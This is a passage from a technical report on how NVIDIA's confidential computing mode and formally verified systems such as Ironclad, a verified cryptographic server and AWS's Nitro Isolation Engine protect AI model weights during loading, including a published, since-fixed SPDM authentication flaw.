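Once a loader has decrypted the weights in CPU memory, it must copy them to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its expansion cards. An operator who controls the host can read and change what crosses this connection, so NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the weights again for the transfer. NVIDIA introduced the mode with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and kept the basic design for the later Blackwell GPUs. Much of the code is closed, and nobody appears to have published a proof for the channel as a whole.

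### From power-on to decrypted weights

NVIDIA's public documents give only an outline of the mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed many of the details on an H100. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open drivers, intercepted calls from its closed libraries and compared the results with its patents. In outline, loading weights takes five steps:

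1. A small processor on the GPU boots from code fixed in the chip. The driver hands it further firmware through unprotected memory, and it starts this firmware only if NVIDIA's signature is valid.
2. NVIDIA's kernel driver, inside the CPU's trusted execution environment, opens a session with the GPU. It uses SPDM, a standard protocol with which devices authenticate each other and agree on keys. Both sides compute a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it.
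3. A verifier program, also inside the CPU's environment, checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report.
4. The loader asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy the weights. The CUDA library encrypts them, with AES-GCM according to *PipeLLM* (2024), and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
5. A copy engine, a unit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.

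The staging buffer is needed because the GPU cannot read the environment's private memory, which the CPU encrypts with its own key. Steps 4 and 5 are partly inferred because the CUDA library is closed-source.

The GPU also blocks the host from the protected region and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read about four million register positions from the host. With the mode switched on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented most of these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether these values are harmless.

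### Attesting the GPU

NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, much as a DICE device derives its keys. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA's root. Three come from the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.

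An owner has to connect this check to the release of the data key. The key service receives the CPU's attestation report, which can show that the server runs an approved loader and verifier, but the verifier determines whether the GPU is acceptable. If the loader continues after a failed check, it may send the weights to a GPU that does not protect them.

NVIDIA offers a developer mode for the H100 so that programmers can measure performance. It behaves like the confidential mode but has its protections disabled. A loader that only tests whether encrypted copies succeed could mistake developer mode for confidential mode.

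### Nonces and key changes

The H100's eight logical copy engines use 32 of the 44 keys. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer at each of two privilege levels, ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. Software sends work to an engine through channels, and all of an engine's channels at the same privilege level share the same two keys. Each channel keeps its own nonce for each direction and increases it after each message, so a replayed ciphertext fails the tag check, as with TLS records.

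The shared keys create a danger, because two channels could reach the same number:

```
channel 1:   5, 6, 7, ...
channel 2:   5, 6, 7, ...
```

If these numbers were the whole nonce, the second channel would repeat every nonce of the first under the same key. NVIDIA therefore has to include a channel number in the nonce or start the channels far enough apart. Gu and colleagues do not say which it does. A proof that nonces never repeat has to cover all channels that share a key, so a contract for one channel's counter would not be enough.

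The counters are unlikely to run out. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed messages of about 517 KB. At that size, a 1 TB file takes about two million messages, and a 12-byte nonce can take far more values than that.

Resetting the GPU deletes the session keys, and a new SPDM session produces new ones. SPDM can also update keys during a session, but Gu and colleagues do not mention updating the copy engines' keys. The TLS standard's limit for AES-GCM is about 390 GB per key. Splitting the file evenly across eight GPUs sends 125 GB to each GPU per load. If a single copy engine handled all of a GPU's data, a server that reloaded the weights without starting a new session would pass the TLS limit during the fourth load. The limit has a wide safety margin, so passing it would slightly weaken the guarantee but not expose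 the weights.

### Open drivers and closed firmware

The code that an outsider can inspect is all on the CPU side:

| Component | Source | Published proof |
|---|---|---|
| kernel driver and the driver that manages shared memory | open | none known |
| SPDM code in the kernel driver | open | of the protocol's design, not of the code |
| CUDA library | closed | none known |
| OpenSSL, which the CUDA library calls for encryption | open | none known for its AES-GCM |
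| GPU firmware | closed | possibly of memory safety in the SPDM code |
| copy engines and their AES circuits | closed | none known |

The driver's SPDM code probably uses or follows libspdm, the protocol's reference implementation, as most SPDM products are likely to do.

The proof that may apply to the firmware comes from a project with AdaCore, a company that sells verification tools. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes an SPDM responder, the program on the device that answers requests. Engineers wrote about 3,000 lines defining the format and order of the messages, and a tool turned these into 135,000 lines of SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. SPARK's verifier then proved that the code has no run-time errors, such as buffer overruns or integer overflows, and that it reads an optional field only when the message contains it. The compiled program is smaller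 than 35 KB.

NVIDIA could have used OpenSPDM, an existing implementation, but wanted code in a safer programming language. AdaCore expected the code to go into firmware for NVIDIA's processors but did not name any products. The processor inside the H100 that answers SPDM requests uses RISC-V, one of the two architectures for which AdaCore compiled the code, so the H100 may run it. AdaCore reports proofs of functional properties only for several critical components, and the project implemented only part of version 1.1 of the SPDM standard.

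### An attack on SPDM that a proof had missed

SPDM can set up a session in several ways. In certificate mode, the device proves its identity with a certificate, and the other side may remain anonymous. In pre-shared key mode, both sides prove that they know a secret key they already share. *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, modelled these modes separately and proved the main security properties of each.

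The same researchers then put all the modes into one model. They used Tamarin, a tool that makes the same assumptions as ProVerif. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, report that Tamarin found an attack on version 1.2 while they were trying to prove that both sides authenticate each other:

1. The attacker opens a session in certificate mode with a fresh public key. The device computes the shared secret, stores the resulting keys and replies.
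2. Instead of the closing message for certificate mode, the attacker sends the one for pre-shared key mode. He computes its authentication tag with the keys from step 1.
3. The device checks the tag with its stored keys. The tag is correct, so the device concludes that the sender knows the pre-shared key.

The attacker had never seen that key. The device did not record which mode the session was in, and the standard did not clearly forbid changing modes during a session. The attack worked on libspdm versions 1.0.0 to 2.3.1, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

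The repair makes the device remember how the session began:

```
closing message for pre-shared key mode:   accept only if the session began in that mode
closing message for certificate mode:      reject if the session began with a pre-shared key
```

libspdm already stored a flag for this purpose, but mainly used it on the requesting side. DMTF, the industry group behind SPDM, added the missing check to both the standard and the library. Cremers and colleagues then proved authentication in every mode, the integrity of measurements and the secrecy of the handshake keys, for any number of devices and sessions. The work took three to four months, and the final model has 71 rules, one for each kind of step that a participant or the attacker can take.

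They deliberately wrote each step as a separate rule. If they had described the device's part in pre-shared key mode as a fixed sequence, as is natural in ProVerif, the closing message could only have followed its own opening message, and the model would have accidentally excluded the attack. Similar shortcuts may hide attacks in other protocol proofs.

The attack also shows how design flaws differ from coding mistakes. A second implementation, in Rust, was vulnerable too, because a memory-safe language does not stop a program from accepting a valid message at the wrong moment. AdaCore's proof against run-time errors would not by itself rule out this flaw either. Like the proofs about the design of TLS, the Tamarin proof does not cover coding mistakes such as a buffer overrun in libspdm's C code. A device needs both kinds of proof, and a third showing that its code follows the Tamarin model.

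This attack probably never put weights on a GPU at risk. It lets an attacker impersonate another party when connecting to the device, whereas a loader mainly needs to verify that the GPU is genuine. The attack also requires the device to support pre-shared keys, which AdaCore's description of NVIDIA's responder doesn't mention.

Some weaknesses in SPDM remain. Manufacturers may define their own messages, and a badly designed one can break the proven guarantees. A device may also keep certificates between connections and check their validity only when it first stores them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) has since made SPDM an international standard.

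### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues found six ways in which data travels between the CPU's environment and the GPU, and looked for leaks in each.

| Data | Weakness |
|---|---|
| commands to the GPU's system processor | the contents are encrypted, but the host can read the headers and change the queue's position markers |
| small memory transfers through that processor | the time taken hints at the amount of data |
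| reports of memory faults | the host can see when a new report arrives |
| commands that set up shared memory management | the commands are signed, but the queue's pointers and completion signals are unprotected |
| commands that erase GPU memory | the host can read the commands and change the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | unknown, because the software is closed |

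The host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the position markers in the first row. Gu and colleagues do not report an attack that steals data this way. A forged completion signal might make the driver treat the GPU's memory as erased when it hasn't been, but the GPU is also designed to wipe its memory on a reset before the host can access it.

The last row matters most for weights. When Gu and colleagues intercepted the CUDA library's calls to OpenSSL, they could see which keys the library used, but they could not follow every copy it made. If a rarely used function placed plaintext in the staging buffer by mistake, the error would show up only if the GPU rejected unencrypted input, and by then the host could have read the data.

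An owner can at least test for this by having the loader copy a file with a known random pattern to the GPU while a program on the host searches the shared memory for that pattern. Finding the pattern would prove a leak, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the search covers only the functions the test used.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not mention a response. They recommend encrypting the exposed headers and pointers, and making transfer durations less informative.

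### Loading one terabyte

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured transfers on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Large encrypted copies from the CPU to one GPU ran at about 10 GB per second. Elsewhere in their paper, they report 3.5 GB per second with encryption and 51.6 without, but do not explain why this encrypted rate is so much lower than 10.

At these rates, copying a 1 TB file would take:

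| | Encryption off, 51.6 GB/s | Encryption on, 10 GB/s | Encryption on, 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| one GPU link at a time | 19 s | 100 s | 286 s |
| eight links at once, 125 GB each | 2.4 s | 12.5 s | 36 s |

The second row is more realistic, since a single B200 has 183 GB of usable memory and cannot hold the whole file. This row assumes that the eight transfers do not slow each other down.

Encryption on the CPU limits the speed of transfers to the GPU. One core of the test server could encrypt 13.9 GB per second with OpenSSL, but NVIDIA's software used only about one core per GPU. Extra threads slowed transfers, and with 16 threads the rate dropped to 5.4 GB per second. A loader should therefore send data to all eight GPUs at once.

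At 10 GB per second, the channel is unlikely to be the slowest part of the path, because a 400-gigabit network link needs 20 seconds to deliver the same file. But at 3.5 GB per second, copying the file to the GPUs would take longer than downloading it.

After loading, the weights stay on the GPU. Well-configured inference was only 1 to 3 percent slower than without the mode, which agrees with the 98 percent of normal speed that NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Unmodified inference software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and the software had to wait for small copies that it could otherwise make in the background.

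### Links between GPUs

When a model is split over several GPUs, they also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On Hopper servers, the mode for eight GPUs, Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink in plaintext for speed, as NVIDIA acknowledges. NVLink traffic is mostly intermediate results during inference, but it can include weights during training or when one GPU copies a model to another. An attacker with access to the links or switches could read those weights.

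Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic they exchange over NVLink. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11 to 18 percent. Summing results across four GPUs slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 16 percent, although their table lists it as 10 percent. Training on eight GPUs became 10 to 13 percent slower, entirely because of the encrypted NVLink traffic.

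GPU memory holds the weights in plaintext. It is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot insert a circuit board between the memory and its socket, which is how attackers have extracted attestation keys from servers. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside.

The mode also prevents network cards from copying data directly to or from GPU memory, so weights moving between GPUs on different servers must pass through both CPUs and both encrypted channels. Each GPU's channel is about a fifth as fast as a 400-gigabit network card, which matters most for the repeated weight updates in reinforcement learning.

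### Encryption in the hardware

NVIDIA documents a second design without staging buffers, in which circuits in the CPU and GPU encrypt everything that crosses PCIe. A standard called TDISP governs how a device joins a trusted execution environment. The environment still authenticates the GPU through SPDM and checks the GPU's report before letting it read and write the environment's private memory directly.

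CUDA would no longer have to select which data to encrypt, so it could not leave any out by mistake. The CPU cores would no longer limit the transfer rate, and a network card that supports the same standard could exchange data directly with the GPU. But the GPU would gain access to memory that it cannot reach today, so a flaw in its firmware could expose more data. The encryption would also move from OpenSSL, whose source code is public, into proprietary circuits.

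The change has been slow. The August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed the B200 only with a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report the same of a later driver and say that Linux first supported PCIe encryption in February 2026. The necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the server that Asad and Grunseid tested that June.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA does not appear to have published machine-checked proofs for any of this encryption hardware.

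### Replacing the cipher on the CPU

As long as the CPU encrypts in software, an owner could try to replace OpenSSL's AES-GCM with a verified version. Gu and colleagues have shown that CUDA will load a modified copy of OpenSSL. An owner could use the same method to pass CUDA's encryption calls to EverCrypt, but would need to write code that converts keys, nonces and buffers between the two interfaces.

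AWS-LC would be easier to connect because its functions resemble OpenSSL's, but its AES-GCM proof doesn't cover additional authenticated data or code that uses AVX-512 instructions. Asad and Grunseid's server supports these instructions, and NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because those versions use them.

The verified code would be slower. At EverCrypt's 3.6 GB per second on one core, sending 125 GB to each of eight GPUs would take about 35 seconds instead of 12.5. Inference would hardly slow down, since encryption used only half a percent of CPU time while a model was generating text.

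A proof of correct encryption would add fairly little when the CPU sends weights to the GPU. The GPU decrypts with its own AES circuits, so if OpenSSL produced a wrong ciphertext or tag, the copy would almost certainly fail. A proof would help more with data coming back from the GPU, because a faulty tag check on the CPU could accept forged results without anyone noticing. Memory safety would also help, since the cipher runs in the same process as the plaintext weights.

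The verified cipher would still get its keys from the kernel driver and its nonces from the closed CUDA library, and it would not detect a repeated nonce. The glue code could record the nonces used with each key and reject repeats, and this check is small enough to verify. But the glue code could not detect data that CUDA copied without calling the cipher.

The owner cannot replace anything on the GPU. Tests can show that the copy engines decrypt valid messages, but not that they reject every forged one or write plaintext only inside the protected region. The owner can refuse a firmware version that NVIDIA has withdrawn, but cannot read the source code of its replacement.

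## Systems verified from end to end

All the verified components described so far connect to unverified code. Two research projects avoided this by verifying all the software on a small machine. AWS instead has proofs for one component, which keeps virtual machines apart on its newest servers.

### Ironclad Apps

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014), in *Ironclad Apps*, built a complete stack of verified software at Microsoft Research. It has a kernel, drivers, system libraries, cryptography (including SHA, HMAC and RSA) and four applications. One application is a notary that numbers documents, so that their owners can later prove which came first. In simplified form, its specification is:

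```
notarise(h):
    counter = counter + 1
    return sign(private_key, counter ‖ h)
```

Ironclad's programs are written in Dafny, which AWS later chose for its Encryption SDK. Users of that SDK have to trust the Dafny compiler. Ironclad's compiler translated the proof annotations along with the code, and a second verifier checked the assembly against them, so this check would have failed if the compiler had introduced a bug.

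The guarantee covers every instruction the processor executes, so the notary can send only what its specification allows, and overlooked code in a driver or library cannot copy the private key into a packet. The Encryption SDK's proofs do not provide this guarantee.

Remote users can check that the machine runs the verified program, because a TPM, a security chip on the motherboard, signs an attestation report that contains the program's public key.

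The trusted base still includes the specifications, the model of the hardware, the verifier, the assembler and the TPM. A TPM doesn't encrypt main memory, so an attacker with an interposer could read the notary's private key from the memory bus.

A weight loader would need a faster cipher than RSA. With a 2,048-bit key and a common padding scheme, RSA can encrypt at most about 245 bytes at a time, so a 1 TB file would take about four billion decryptions, or 47 days at 1,000 per second. Adding AES-GCM would solve this, but the drivers and kernel would also have to handle several gigabytes per second.

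### One theorem for a small server

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, verified all the software on a demonstration device. The device does nothing but flip one bit when it receives an authenticated network message, which could open or close a garage door. Its public-key cryptography uses arithmetic code generated by Fiat-Crypto, and its software runs without an operating system.

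Ironclad's users have to trust a large automatic verifier. The server's users rely instead on Coq's small proof checker, which confirms a single theorem about the server's machine code and the network traffic it receives and sends. The theorem doesn't mention C or any other programming language, so nobody has to trust a compiler.

The proofs behind it are less uniform. Erbsen and colleagues verified some libraries as mathematical functions, by rewriting one formula into another. They verified others as C-like programs or directly as machine code, using separation logic, a method for reasoning about which part of memory each piece of code may use. The team was much more productive in some of these styles than in others, and it recommends only some of them.

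A theorem about network input must cover packets that an attacker chooses. Erbsen's doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, explains a way of defining programming languages that makes this easier. For a step that receives a packet, the rule looks like this:

```
receive() guarantees Q
    if, for every possible packet p,
    the state after receiving p satisfies Q
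```

The compiler's proof uses the same definition. If a program is correct for every packet, the machine code compiled from it is too. According to the thesis, this style greatly simplifies compiler proofs.

The theorem also guarantees that the server always finishes its work within a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't guarantee that forging a message is hard, which depends on the cryptography.

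### What a joined proof rules out

Suppose that a loader receives 4,096 bytes of encrypted weights followed by a 16-byte tag. One team has verified the parser and another the decryption function, and both call their length `len`:

```
parse(message)
    ensures:   body has len readable bytes

decrypt(key, nonce, body, len)
    requires:  body has len + 16 readable bytes
```

The parser includes the tag in the length it returns, 4,112 bytes, but the decryption function expects the length without the tag. When the glue code passes 4,112 to it, the function reads 4,128 bytes, 16 more than the buffer holds. The proofs of the two functions are still correct, but neither covers the glue code.

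In a joined proof, the programmer has to show that the parser's guarantee implies the decryption function's requirement. It doesn't, so the proof fails. The programmer then has to check that the message is at least 16 bytes long and subtract 16 from its length.

Some mismatches between functions violate no precondition. Curve25519 stores the lowest byte of a number first, and P-256 stores the highest first. If one function writes the bytes 01 00 to mean 1, a function with the opposite convention reads them as 256. A contract that requires only an array of bytes accepts either order. Trying to prove a theorem about the whole device exposes the mistake, because the server would reject messages that its specification requires it to accept.

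People therefore no longer have to trust the specifications between components. AWS-LC's withdrawn P-384 proofs did not connect their two specifications of field arithmetic in this way.

People must still read the outermost specification. If it did not require a counter or timestamp in the messages, the theorem would imply that an attacker can flip the bit again by resending an old message.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

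AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and put it into service in 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processors, where it is always on. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes it as a separation kernel, a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal program that divides a machine into isolated compartments.

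The existing Nitro Hypervisor was too complex for this kind of proof because it also contained business logic and device drivers. AWS moved the isolation code into a new engine written in Rust and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' memory. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to start and how much memory they get, but it must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before carrying it out.

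Much of this work consists of maintaining translation tables, which map each virtual machine's memory addresses to physical ones. If a wrong entry pointed two customers' machines at the same physical page, each could read the other's data.

AWS proved memory safety, functional correctness and the absence of run-time errors. It also proved confidentiality, with a method that compares two situations that differ only in what one customer's machine holds. Suppose that machine A holds either base-2 or base-3. When A shuts down, the engine gives one of its memory pages to machine B:

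| | A held base-2 | A held base-3 |
|---|---|---|
| B reads the page if the engine has not erased it | part of base-2 | part of base-3 |
| B reads the page if the engine has erased it | zeros | zeros |

In the first row, B can tell the two situations apart, so information has leaked. AWS proved that if an observer cannot distinguish two states before a step, it cannot distinguish them afterwards, except through information the guest is allowed to release. A separate integrity proof shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of the others.

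The model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in 2025 (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) to 330,000 in 2026. The line count is a poor measure of the program's size. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that specifications make up much of the total, including a description of the Graviton5 processor, the Rust code and the security properties. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant AWS used, checked a quarter of a million lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

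### What the engine's proofs leave out

AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proofs cover only the engine, and so far only part of it. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report in a 2026 conference abstract that the proofs cover the operations for managing virtual machines, power management for guests, some utility functions and part of the handling of memory faults and similar interruptions. Proofs for managing PCI devices and for the virtual interrupt controller are still to come. *Formalization of security* notes that researchers had already proved confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, Linux's hypervisor. Nitro's verification is therefore new mainly because the hypervisor is in commercial use.

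In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware among the verification's assumptions. The seL4 microkernel, which inspired the project, has proofs that extend to the compiled binary.

A Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, and several may call the engine at once. According to Mulligan, AWS verified the locks that coordinate them with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Unless another proof connects the results, someone has to check by hand that the lock behaviour assumed in the main proof matches what Iris and Verus established. This gap is similar to the one between the two meanings of `len`.

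Saidi says AWS plans to extend the proofs to every major part of the engine that affects security and to maintain them as it adds features. It also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but he gives no date and does not say who will qualify. The general proof library, AutoCorrode, has been open source since 2025, and PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) gave researchers a hands-on tutorial on the verification. Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) cites an outside review by NCC Group, but that review dates from 2023, before AWS announced the engine.

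### Compared with a server that loads weights

| | Ironclad Apps | Cryptographic server | Nitro Isolation Engine | Weight server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | short requests | one bit per message | isolation of virtual machines | a terabyte, ideally in under a minute |
| Devices | network card, TPM | network interface | proofs for PCI devices still to come | network cards, disks, often eight GPUs |
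| Processor | x86 | RISC-V | Arm, up to 192 cores | usually Intel or AMD |
| Verified software | everything on the machine | everything on the device | part of one component | a few algorithms, if the owner selects them |

The Nitro engine is the only one of the three that operates at the scale of a cloud server. Once the engine has set up a virtual machine's memory, the processor uses the translation tables directly, so the engine doesn't process the weights itself. Verified isolation should therefore do little to slow a loader that is decrypting a large file.

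The missing device proofs matter more because GPUs are PCI devices. AWS lists servers with recent NVIDIA GPUs for NitroTPM attestation, but none of them uses Graviton5. Even if one did, the engine's proofs would not cover the GPU's firmware, which is closed and largely unproved. An owner who runs a separate key service could benefit sooner, because the service needs no GPU and handles little data.

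The amount of code is a larger obstacle for the weight server. By 2016, Ironclad's researchers had applied their tools to more than 70,000 lines, including distributed systems, according to PLDI (2016). seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of C, and its first proof had about 250,000 lines, or 25 for each line of code. At that ratio, a Linux kernel cut down to one million lines would need 25 million lines of proof, not counting the GPU driver or the machine learning software. Memory-safe languages and better automation could lower the ratio, but a smaller loader would probably save more work.

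Updates add to the work of verification. A cloud server's software changes often, and proofs about an old GPU driver may not hold for a new one. Wilson says AWS proves the engine's modules separately and then composes them, so engineers can keep a module's proof as long as its code and the contracts it relies on stay the same. Changing a contract can affect the proofs of other modules. If the parser's `len` no longer counted the tag, the proof of every function that calls the parser would need checking again, though Isabelle could do the checking itself in minutes.

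### Attempts to join the parts

The Ironclad researchers then set out to replace the software behind HTTPS. That effort became part of Project Everest, which never completed its proof of the TLS handshake. In 2025, Bhargavan listed verified cryptography, parsers and record layers as separate components, each of which had taken many student-years.

Recent projects, such as the COSE program built on EverCBOR and the TLS 1.3 implementation that AI agents wrote in F*, combine some of the pieces, but neither of these two isolates itself from other software. According to a Wilson session at the same 2026 conference, AWS has also proved properties of the Nitro System's early boot firmware and of one interface of its controller. These proofs extend the evidence to layers below the isolation engine.

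AI agents may make larger proofs practical. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses such agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, on RISC-V. A verified kernel could in principle run beneath a verified network program, although xv6 is a teaching kernel with no GPU drivers.

Nobody appears to have published a system that joins verified decryption, parsing and isolation in one proof. The existing parts can't all run on the same machine, because EverCrypt and AWS-LC have verified AES-GCM only for x86-64 processors and the Nitro engine runs only on Arm. On Graviton5, an owner could use HACL*'s ChaCha20-Poly1305 instead, but would still have to write the code that connects it to the key service and the file.
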